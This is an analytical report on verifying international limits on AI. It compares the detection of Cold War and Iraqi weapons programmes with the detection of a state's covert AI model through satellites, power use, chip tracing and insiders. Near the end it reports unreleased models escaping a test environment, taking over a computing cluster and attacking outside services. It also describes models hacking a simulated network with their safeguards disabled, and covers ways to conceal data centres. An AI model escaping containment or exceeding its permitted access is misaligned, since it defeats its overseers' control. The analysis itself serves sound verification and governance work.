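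South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then dismantled them, all without public confirmation until President F. W. de Klerk announced it in March 1993. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* describes how IAEA inspectors, with full access to sites, staff and production records, then checked that South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium. They could confirm this to within about 25 kilograms, which is roughly the amount the agency considers enough for one bomb.

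The bias is smaller among states whose secrets came out for reasons that had little to do with how closely anyone was watching. Iraq lost a war, the Soviet Union collapsed and South Africa changed course. In all three, outsiders then learned of weapons that they had missed or been unable to confirm. Three countries are too few to give a rate, and states in upheaval may not be typical, but these three suggest that the list of known cases makes detection look better than it is. Large missile forces are the exception, since even after the Soviet collapse it is not widely believed that either side had secretly kept far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed.

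### What made weapons visible

The table compares how the weapons and projects looked from above with how outsiders eventually learned of them.

| Weapon or project | Appearance from above | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles in Cuba | Launch sites with equipment that analysts knew | Aerial photographs, after reports from witnesses |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Two very large buildings of a known type | Satellite photographs |
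| Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya | Large buildings with no familiar pattern | War, inspections and a defector |
| Nuclear warheads in Cuba | Lightly guarded bunkers and a few vans | Ship tracking, then Soviet veterans and documents |
| Iraq's biological weapons | Ordinary-looking bombs and warheads | Missing growth medium, then a defection |
| Soviet biological programme | Mostly civilian institutes and factories | Defectors |

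The weapons that stayed hidden did so mainly because they were small. The National Academies point out that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons. Their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, and shielding can shorten that distance. Purpose-built nuclear bunkers are easy to recognise in satellite pictures, but a state trying to cheat would more likely use a warehouse on an industrial estate, with few guards and a plausible cover story.

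Observers get more than one chance to spot something at a fixed site, but repeated pictures help only if analysts know what they are looking for. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still there when a satellite finally photographed it. The bunker at Bejucal was also fixed, and American aircraft photographed it on three days in a single week, but analysts did not recognise what it was.

Whether analysts recognised what they saw depended on the equipment. They quickly recognised the medium-range missiles in Cuba, a type they knew, but mistook the nuclear cruise missiles there for something else and could not tell what the Tarmiya plant in Iraq was for. Wrong expectations could be just as harmful as unfamiliar equipment. The CIA looked for warheads in Cuba behind double fences, which the storage sites did not have.

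The number of people who knew is a poor guide to whether a secret would be discovered. About 42,000 Soviet troops served in Cuba, and although most of them presumably knew nothing about the warheads, the size of the force itself stayed secret for a quarter of a century. The Soviet biological programme occupied dozens of institutes for nearly two decades. It mattered more whether people who knew could reach an outsider. Cubans who saw missile convoys could write to the CIA or flee to Florida. The Soviet soldiers who guarded the warheads went home to a country where talking about them was a crime.

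The National Academies nevertheless consider human sources the surest way to find a hidden stock of nuclear weapons. Their study discusses making it easier for insiders to come forward, through confidential interviews with inspectors and national laws that would require people to report violations and protect those who did. A government planning to cheat could screen its staff for likely informers, but it could never be certain that every employee would stay loyal.

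## What exposure led to in each case

The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba 13 days after American photo interpreters found them, but took more than six years to agree to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. The Americans had good photographs in both cases, so the quality of the evidence does not explain the difference. Iraq lost its nuclear equipment to bombing and inspectors, but its officials hid documents for years and kept the scientists together.

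### Six days of secrecy over Cuba

Kennedy saw the evidence on the morning of 16 October 1962 and announced it publicly on the evening of 22 October. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, an outline of its published documents on the crisis, shows that the discussion changed a lot in those six days. At first Kennedy's advisers mostly talked about attacking the missile sites. But Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, and General Taylor doubted that air strikes would destroy everything. They also opposed warning Khrushchev first, because a warning would give Soviet crews time to make the missiles operational.

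By 18 October the group was considering a naval blockade, partly because it expected American allies to object to an attack. That afternoon Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko visited the White House and defended Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba without mentioning the missiles. Kennedy did not tell him what the aircraft had photographed. If the news had come out on the first day, Kennedy would have had to respond while an air strike was still the leading option.

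The advisers called the blockade a "quarantine" for reasons of international law. It took effect on the morning of 24 October, and by the afternoon Soviet ships were turning back. This kept more weapons out, but it did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba, some of which were operational.

### The bargain with Khrushchev

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy suggesting a settlement based on an American promise not to invade Cuba. A Soviet intelligence officer hinted to an American journalist that the Soviet Union would dismantle the missiles if the United States made that promise publicly. In a second letter the next day, Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. Kennedy answered the first letter and ignored the second. He offered to lift the quarantine and not to invade if the Soviet Union removed its offensive weapons under proper verification.

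That evening, after Soviet forces had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The two sides recorded the meeting differently. In the American account, Kennedy said that the United States would remove the missiles if the Soviet Union did not. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, also reported a threat to bomb the bases, but wrote that Kennedy had asked for an answer the next day as "a request, and not an ultimatum".

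They also discussed the American missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy said these could be gone in four or five months, but the president could not say so publicly because an open trade would divide NATO. Robert Kennedy later crossed this promise out of his report of the meeting. When Khrushchev put the arrangement in a letter, Robert Kennedy returned the letter and asked to keep the matter out of writing, according to a telegram from Dobrynin on 30 October. Holland writes that the trade remained an unconfirmed rumour for nearly three decades.

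Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's public terms on 28 October, probably most urgently because of the danger of an American attack. The promise about Turkey may not have been essential, given the hint two days earlier that a no-invasion pledge might be enough. But Kennedy preferred a trade to attacking Cuba, and Rusk later recalled that Kennedy had approved a plan for the United Nations to arrange a trade if necessary.

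### Counting missiles at sea

Kennedy wanted United Nations inspectors in Cuba to check that the missiles were removed. Castro refused to admit them, and the Soviet government could not or would not make him. So American warships drew alongside the departing Soviet ships and photographed their cargo. On 8 November the Soviet negotiator, Vasily Kuznetsov, announced that all 42 missiles had left.

Kennedy (1962), in *President Kennedy's Statement on Cuba*, told Americans on 20 November that inspection at sea had confirmed the removal of the number of missiles the Soviet Union had reported. The evidence was weaker than his statement suggested. Coleman (2007), in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, found that by 10 November American observers had counted only 33 missile transporters leaving. Analysts had also photographed only 33 missiles in Cuba, but they had no compelling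 reason to disbelieve the Soviet total of 42, so officials accepted it. Even a perfect count at sea would have shown only that the declared missiles had gone, and Rusk wondered aloud in a White House meeting whether the withdrawal might be a gigantic hoax.

The two governments had also not agreed on which weapons counted as "offensive". The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the Soviet Union to remove almost anything that could carry a nuclear weapon, including fighter aircraft and patrol boats. Khrushchev objected, and Kennedy insisted only on the Il-28 bombers. He kept the quarantine in place until Khrushchev agreed on 20 November to withdraw them within a month. American preparations for an invasion had peaked only five days earlier, so Khrushchev still had reason to take the threat seriously.

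Kennedy's advisers decided on 7 November not to insist that the Soviet Union remove its short-range Luna rockets. Intelligence officials could not say whether nuclear warheads for the rockets were in Cuba, and advised policymakers to assume that they were. Coleman therefore argues that the administration knowingly accepted this risk, although it never learned about the nuclear cruise missiles. Kennedy preferred to let the rockets and the remaining Soviet troops stay because he expected Khrushchev to want a formal guarantee against invasion in return for withdrawing them.

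There was no formal settlement. After weeks of further talks, the two governments told the United Nations in a joint letter that they could not resolve every issue. Kennedy's assurance that the United States would not invade depended on Cuba's behaviour and on offensive weapons being kept out. Because no inspectors were on the ground, American aircraft kept flying over the island to check.

### Denials and offers over Krasnoyarsk

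The United States began asking the Soviet Union to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar soon after finding it in 1983. Soviet officials answered that it was for tracking objects in space, and continued to say so after December 1986, when Katayev conceded in his internal note that the radar contradicted the ABM Treaty. He also mentioned in the note the "numerous explanations" Moscow had given the Americans.

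In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) describes a four-hour tour in which the group took about 1,000 photographs. The visitors also brought home concrete samples. They found poor workmanship and no protection against nuclear blast, and thought the radar was at least two years from completion. They concluded that it did not violate the treaty "at this time".

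The State Department rightly rejected this conclusion. The visit produced useful evidence that the radar was badly suited to directing a missile defence, but it could not change where the radar stood or which way it faced. The treaty forbade each side to "deploy" early-warning radars in such places, which perhaps left room to argue that an unfinished one was allowed. But if the United States had waited for the radar to work before objecting, it would have lost the years of warning that the treaty was meant to provide.

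Soviet builders stopped work soon afterwards. In July 1988, Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms control official, said the halt came in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The newspaper's *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to October 1988, which must be wrong because Karpov had already described it by then. In August 1988, American officials said only that they had seen a slowdown.

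Meanwhile, Soviet leaders were trying to get something in return for giving up the radar. In November 1987, six senior Soviet officials signed *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), which suggested mothballing the radar if the United States did the same with two of its own. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. Such a promise would have helped restrain President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a missile defence based partly in space.

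Karpov made a similar offer publicly in July 1988. Three days later the Soviet news agency Tass said the offer covered only the equipment, not the station itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tass Corrects Report on Radar Base Offer to U.S* (1988). In September Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research. A West European ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with neither side willing to give way over an admission of guilt.

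### The American radars in Greenland and England

The Soviet government accused the United States of breaking the same article of the ABM Treaty with two early-warning radars, one at Thule in Greenland and one under construction at Fylingdales in England.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a September 1988 argument about the new radars between Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. Shultz replied that both sites already had radars when the treaty was signed, and that the treaty let the United States keep and modernise them. Karpov objected that none of the old radars was a phased array, and that the new ones were far more powerful than the treaty allowed abroad.

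The Soviet complaint was serious, because replacing an old radar with a much more capable type stretches the meaning of "modernise". But it did not excuse Krasnoyarsk, where there was no earlier radar to replace. The American radars were also far from the United States, and so poorly placed to help defend its interior. The Americans had visited Krasnoyarsk, and Shevardnadze asked for a visit to Thule. Shultz was unenthusiastic, and said a visit would only show that the radar was being modernised.

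### Why the radar came down

American officials disagreed about whether to declare the violation a material breach, meaning one serious enough to entitle the United States to suspend or leave the treaty. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Joint Chiefs and the State Department opposed this at a White House meeting in July 1988. They argued that the United States had no forbidden project it wanted to start, while the Soviet Union could build a national missile defence fairly quickly if the treaty ended. The Pentagon's civilian leaders and the CIA were among those in favour, because the Soviet Union could soon install radar equipment in the buildings if they were left standing.

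Reagan put off the decision and instead refused to conclude other agreements. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said that the United States could not conclude a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar existed, and that even a complete halt in construction would not be enough.

In September 1988 Nitze and Timbie told Shultz, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, that the Soviet Union had to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them. The power supply and support buildings might stay. They wanted to eliminate any early-warning capability at the site and to restore the construction time that the treaty's negotiators had counted on in 1972. Keeping the original buildings for a space research centre would have let the Soviet Union complete a radar there sooner if it ever changed its mind.

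In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that it was an early-warning radar built inland to save money. On 23 October he admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament and said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters". That claim is hard to believe, since Katayev had conceded the breach in 1986 and Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 paper on how to trade the radar away.

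Demolition was slower still. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported in late May that American officials had only just seen signs of it.

Arms Control Wonk attributes the Soviet decision to give up the radar to Gorbachev's wish for a treaty reducing long-range nuclear forces. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) quotes a 1990 American report that credited the US government's "uncompromising demand" for compliance. Both explanations are probably right, but the United States had been making that demand since 1983, with little effect until the Soviet Union had a leader who badly wanted the treaty the Americans were withholding. The radar was also unfinished and of limited military value, which made it easier to give up.

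### Disarming Iraq

Iraq had much less choice, because it had lost a war, it was under economic sanctions, and the coalition could bomb it again. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required the IAEA to destroy, remove or render harmless every part of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and then to monitor the country so that it could not rebuild, according to the agency's report published by the Acronym Institute.

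The first inspectors seem to have stopped one project without knowing it. Iraq had accepted the ceasefire terms, but according to Albright and Hamza, Iraqi documents from about May 1991 still called for moving equipment from Tuwaitha to Tarmiya to process reactor fuel that contained highly enriched uranium. An inspection team then arrived at Tarmiya.

Once inspectors found equipment, they could get rid of it fairly easily. The IAEA published a photograph of Iraqi workers at Tuwaitha pouring concrete into glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle radioactive material. By October 1998 inspectors had eliminated or converted to permitted uses essentially all the known pre-war nuclear facilities and equipment.

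Information was much harder to remove. Iraq obstructed inspectors and hid documents even though this prolonged the sanctions and cost it much oil revenue. Albright and Hamza believed Iraq still had a fairly complete set of papers in 1998, three years after it handed over files following Hussein Kamel's defection. Iraq also used force and intimidation to keep its teams of scientists together, and trained new scientists at its universities. After the war, weapon designers continued to work six days a week on theoretical problems, including computer simulations of a nuclear explosion. Hamza says he was involved in a 1991 plan for a company in Jordan that would have made neutron generators for the oil industry and, secretly, for nuclear weapons. He believes the company was never set up.

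Albright and Hamza estimated that Iraq could build a nuclear device in two to 12 months if it obtained enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium from abroad. They expected Iraq to have made progress since the Gulf War, which now looks too pessimistic because the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the programme after 1991. But inspectors in the 1990s could not have proved that there was no such effort. Albright and Hamza pointed out that finding no evidence of activity is different from having evidence that there is none. Iraq's long record of lying made this difference matter more. Iraq had given up most of its programme, yet other governments continued to suspect it until the invasion of 2003.

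### Looking for undeclared sites

Iraq's programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected (Hirsch, 2004), and its exposure led the IAEA to strengthen its safeguards. The agency said it could carry out some reforms under its existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. Its director general gave member states a draft of the new powers in December 1995. The result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state can choose to sign (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017). By October 2017, 148 countries had signed a protocol and 129 protocols were in force.

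A government with an Additional Protocol must describe every building on a nuclear site, including those that contain no nuclear material. It must also report the manufacture of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts and electromagnetic separators, and trade in listed nuclear equipment.

Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also ask to visit places outside declared sites to investigate suspicious activity. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, governments must give inspectors visas within a month, valid for repeated visits over at least a year. This makes it harder to delay an inspection with paperwork.

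Inspectors may also take environmental samples at undeclared sites. They wipe dust from surfaces, and laboratories check it for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The proportions of uranium isotopes can show whether someone has enriched the uranium. These particles are hard to clean up completely, so evidence may remain even after a government removes the machines.

Such powers would probably have exposed some of Iraq's work at Tuwaitha, where scientists were testing separation machines close to the buildings inspectors visited. They would have been less useful at Tarmiya unless someone had given the inspectors a reason to go there. A government planning to cheat can also decline to sign, although, according to Hirsch, American readiness to accept a protocol helped persuade many countries to do the same early on.

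### Comparing the responses

| | Cuba | Krasnoyarsk | Iraq's nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from discovery to reversal | 13 days to an agreement, and about three and a half weeks to remove the missiles | Just over six years to an unconditional promise, and nearly seven to the start of demolition | Bombing stopped the work before inspectors identified it, and destroying the equipment took years |
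| Leverage | Blockade, threat of attack, no-invasion assurance and the secret promise on Turkey | Refusal to conclude a nuclear arms treaty, and threat to declare a material breach | Military defeat, sanctions and threat of more force |
| Access | Ships at sea and flights over Cuba, but no inspectors on the ground | A four-hour visit by legislators in 1987 | Formally anywhere, but often obstructed |
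| What remained | Some Soviet troops and short-range missiles | Experience of building large radars | Scientists, expertise and hidden documents |

The United States could spend six years arguing about the radar because the radar was unfinished and would not have been very dangerous on its own. In Cuba some missiles were already operational, so Kennedy had to accept a much greater risk of war to get a quick result. He also offered Khrushchev something in return for removing the missiles, and Gorbachev could expect a treaty he wanted if he gave up the radar. Iraq was promised relief from sanctions if it disarmed, but it still did not tell the whole truth.

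A government that wants to disarm is far easier to check than one that doesn't. In South Africa, one of three countries covered by a former inspector's account for SIPRI (2023), inspectors were confirming a decision to disarm that the government had already carried out. In Iraq, they had to find what officials were trying to keep, and a scientist's knowledge or a copied document was much easier to keep than a 50-ton magnet. In this respect, the weights of an AI model would be closer to the document than to the magnet.

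## What a covert AI model would show when it is put to use

In Cuba, the launch sites gave American analysts a second chance to find the missiles. A state that has secretly trained an AI model may not need to build anything comparable, because it can run the model on the chips it used for training, with the same power supply and cooling.

The closest equivalent of a launch site is therefore the data centre, which can both train the model and run it. If outsiders did not notice the building during training, it need not change in any way they could notice when its owners put the model to use. Outsiders would have more time to look, which helped with the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a disguise that worked through months of training would probably keep working.

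The owners could also move the model to a smaller site. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that creating the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a developer has published such a model, others can modify it and run it on a modest scale for thousands of dollars, using consumer hardware. A state's secret model might need better machines, but its owners can move the weights to any site with enough chips.

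A covert model might be even better hidden in a data centre that everyone knows about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that locating a data centre falls far short of determining what its owners use it for. Measurements of power use may help distinguish training from other work, but they are too coarse to show whether a data centre is running a permitted model or a banned one. By contrast, a photograph of a missile on its transporter in Cuba left little doubt about what the missile was for.

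### Further AI research

A state might use a covert model to help build a better one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examined how governments could check a ban on such work and found that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Even that footprint can be tiny. According to an earlier study that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Eight such chips draw roughly as much power as an electric shower, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

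Larger experiments are harder to hide. Many ideas that work in a small test fail in a big one, and some of the most important improvements vary in benefit with scale. A covert project might therefore test its results in large data centres that inspectors already monitor, since most of the world's chips would be there. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training code in those data centres for undeclared methods. This could expose a secret research programme through its results, but only if the programme did not have enough hidden chips to run the tests elsewhere.

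Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. Intelligence agencies could watch for well-known researchers who stop publishing or take unexplained jobs, but a covert research model would replace such researchers. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most AI research, a project will need only computing power. That may happen soon, since IFP, an American think tank, reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate their research by 2028.

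Such research would mainly produce a better model. If the state released it, outside testers might notice that it was more capable than the known chips and methods could explain. Scher includes such tests among the possible checks, but they would reveal nothing if the state kept the better model secret too.

### Cyber operations

A model that breaks into computer networks has effects outside the data centre that others might detect, but the people who use it for spying will try to keep the victims from noticing. Baker and colleagues add that checking the AI products a country offers to the public would not reveal a model it used only for cyber attacks.

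A victim who discovers the attack still has to work out who was responsible. Harack and colleagues note that attackers can disguise an attack's origin, and that states can develop and stockpile cyber weapons in secret. For this reason, they think robust agreements on producing such weapons are infeasible. To prove that another state had broken an AI agreement, the victim would also have to show that an AI model had carried out the attack, and that the model was forbidden rather than one anybody could use. An unusual number of simultaneous break-ins, or several attacks through previously unknown flaws, would be grounds for suspicion but would not establish which model was involved.

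A model might also be exposed by doing something its owners did not intend. According to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A similar accident could expose a government's secret model, but relying on one would be rash. The government could also deny owning the model or blame criminals.

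### Military planning

Armed forces could use a covert model to compare plans of attack, organise supplies or look for weaknesses in an opponent's defences. Their headquarters and bases already contain secure computers that have many lawful uses and that outsiders cannot inspect. A few more racks of chips would not stand out, and their power use would be part of a base's ordinary demand. Most of the people who knew about them would be officers and technicians who could go to prison for talking.

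A plan written by a model can look just like one from a capable staff. Other governments might see its effects in an exercise, for example if units moved or resupplied faster than expected, but better training could also explain that. The clearest evidence might come only in a war.

Baker and colleagues consider a rule restricting advanced models specialised for military purposes. They note that narrow military uses may need little computing, so the checks they propose for large data centres might miss them. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about checking what happens in data centres, but not about AI in weapons. They expect that even after five years of serious work, outsiders could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, partly because governments would not want to reveal how the weapons work.

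For these reasons, Harack and colleagues prefer agreements that limit how states make powerful AI rather than how they use it. They compare this to controlling coal and steel instead of tanks. When AI is used for research, cyber operations or military planning, its effects are ambiguous or appear late, so the data centre is usually the most promising thing to look for.

### How small a data centre satellites can find

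Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs bulky outdoor equipment to get rid of it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used this in *How to Catch a GPU* to estimate the size below which a data centre becomes hard to find. They concluded that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) if the owner has not tried to hide them.

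The table summarises how a site's appearance changes with its size.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Other places that look or behave similarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
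| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look odd. A state that wanted to hide its chips might therefore put them in a large factory or office block, where cooling towers would attract less attention. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

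The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program for recognising data centres. In the test, it identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The smallest was a university cluster.

This is weak evidence for a precise limit. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites in the test, and a perfect score on five would be much weaker evidence than a perfect score on 500. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could lie anywhere in that range. The physical argument is stronger, since cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have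 better methods than they have made public.

The smallest site that satellites can reliably find has 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is a high limit for some purposes. A draft treaty that Scher and other researchers proposed in 2025 would start monitoring groups of chips at 16 H100s, so the satellite limit is more than 600 times as high.

### Electricity, noise and network traffic

A data centre uses a lot of electricity day and night, whereas demand in most commercial buildings falls in the evening. Electricity companies could look for this pattern in their records, although a foreign government would need their cooperation or would have to steal the data. The search would also produce many false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses some company and Chinese sites. The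 United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 megawatts. A state could also avoid the electricity companies by generating its own power.

Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites and photograph a building from the side, but they capture only the outside and need access to the airspace. Instruments on the ground can pick up vibration from fans and compressors or electromagnetic signals from computers. The instruments have to be close to the building, so they are useful for checking a suspected site, including one underground, but not for searching a country.

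Network traffic is no more helpful. When thousands of chips train a model together, they exchange huge amounts of data over cables inside the building. The owners can disconnect this internal network from the internet completely. They would need outside connections to use the model for cyber attacks, but could route these through ordinary channels that many other people use.

### Hidden sites and missing chips

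Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could possibly hide a data centre with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Hiding 100,000 would be difficult, since that many would use about 100 megawatts, but they do not think outsiders could rule it out with full confidence. They say researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment, so this range is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Baker and colleagues are more sceptical about satellites and treat them only as a supplement to other methods. They point out that a state could build a data centre underground or underwater, or divide the work among many smaller sites. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the 10-megawatt limit applies to owners who are not hiding anything, and a state breaking an agreement would have a reason to hide. But hiding makes the project harder and riskier. Few companies know how to build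 underwater data centres, for instance, and each contractor adds people who might talk.

Another approach is to count the chips and trace where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

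Knowing who owns a chip is easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI traced nearly four fifths of the chips to an owner, but the data centres it had identified held only 15 percent of them. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a broader search would presumably locate more.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It may be too low, because a chip with a known owner may still be misused. For example, a government could secretly take over chips from one of its own companies, and they would still be counted as traced.

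Large-scale cheating would also be possible even if the count were very accurate. If investigators accounted for 99 percent of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would still be missing, enough for 20 sites of 10,000 chips each.

### Why a covert model might still come to light

Outsiders would probably notice the most ambitious uses. One copy of a model can plan an operation or write some code, but a state that wanted to transform its economy or speed up all its research would probably need to run a great many copies at once, which could take as many chips as training the model. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, but they admit that it is "not clear" that the use of an advanced model has to be large to be dangerous.

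The argument from scale is strongest for research, where large experiments still matter. But according to Scher, nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power holds back AI research. If better ideas can make up for fewer chips, a hidden project could do more with a site that satellites cannot find.

Chips should also become easier to count if governments start early. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and later check random samples to confirm that the chips were where their owners claimed. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work today, and that governments would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. The main problem would be the millions of chips already in use.

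It may even be possible to disable hidden chips without finding them. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would shut down or slow down unless they regularly received permission to continue. A secret data centre full of them would soon be useless. But chip security has a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection on an Intel security component that had a high official rating. Replacing existing chips would also be expensive, since four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

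Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data centres today, but could do so after about five years of serious work together. They would need to install monitoring equipment in data centres and build a neutral site where both sides could run tests without seeing each other's secrets. This system would cover the data centres that a state had declared, but governments would still depend on satellites and spies to find the others. Harack and colleagues expect these to reveal a rival's broad activities, such as its investment in chips and power supplies, but not to give reliable details of what its computers are doing.

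IFP similarly recommends that American intelligence agencies track foreign computing power much as they track nuclear material, by combining satellite and infrared images with intercepted communications, informants and records of chip sales. It argues that technical checks on reported data centres cannot make an agreement work without high confidence that the other side has no large unreported ones.

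### People who know

For the smallest sites, an insider may be the only realistic source. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are likely to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. An agreement could offer informants money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

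Training a leading model has usually involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. The real numbers were higher, because these lists mostly left out people such as construction workers and suppliers' staff.

But these people made the models. Using one secretly could take far fewer people, and Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence work would reliably reveal a small deployment. By contrast, the Soviet Union sent tens of thousands of troops to Cuba to install and protect its missiles. A government could choose a few loyal people to run its model and keep them under close watch. People who had trained the model would still know it existed, but they might not know how the government was using it.

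AI could further reduce the number of people involved by taking over their work. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might replace some of the lost informants if developers trained them to report violations and refuse to help with them. A government could try to remove this behaviour from its own model, but the people who removed it could then report having done so.

### The models that companies have not released

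AI companies already use powerful models that the public cannot access. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. The article drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates, including over whether to keep future models for internal use only. None of this broke an international agreement, but it shows that public products are a poor guide to a developer's best model.

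It also gives some support to the idea that insiders talk. Reporters learned that the models existed and that many employees thought them too dangerous to release. But these employees worked for private companies in a country with a free press, and could join a public debate. Officials running a secret government project would face much harsher punishment for talking, and might believe that the project was protecting their country. The article also left out the details outsiders would need to find a hidden model, such as where it was running or on how many chips.

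The companies themselves had revealed some of the models' abilities. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Anyone could conclude from these results that the companies had better models than the ones they had released. But the companies chose to publish them, and a government that used a similar model to design weapons or break codes would have good reason to keep its results secret.

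### A network break-in for $168

In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published new evidence on how much computing a cyber operation needs. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network had stronger security than one the institute had used in April, and the testers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

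Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, so a real company with alert defenders would probably be harder to attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

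The testers had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models for attacks. This makes the test a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do, but not to what a state could do with its own model, which would not need such safeguards.

The cost is the most important result for detection. If an hour on one H100 costs $2, $168 pays for 84 hours on a single chip, or about four hours on 20 chips. A state secretly running its own model might pay more, because it would need enough chips to hold the whole model and could not share them with millions of customers. Even so, it could probably carry out a few operations at a time with far fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, a site with 10,000 would have enough computing power for about 120 such runs an hour.

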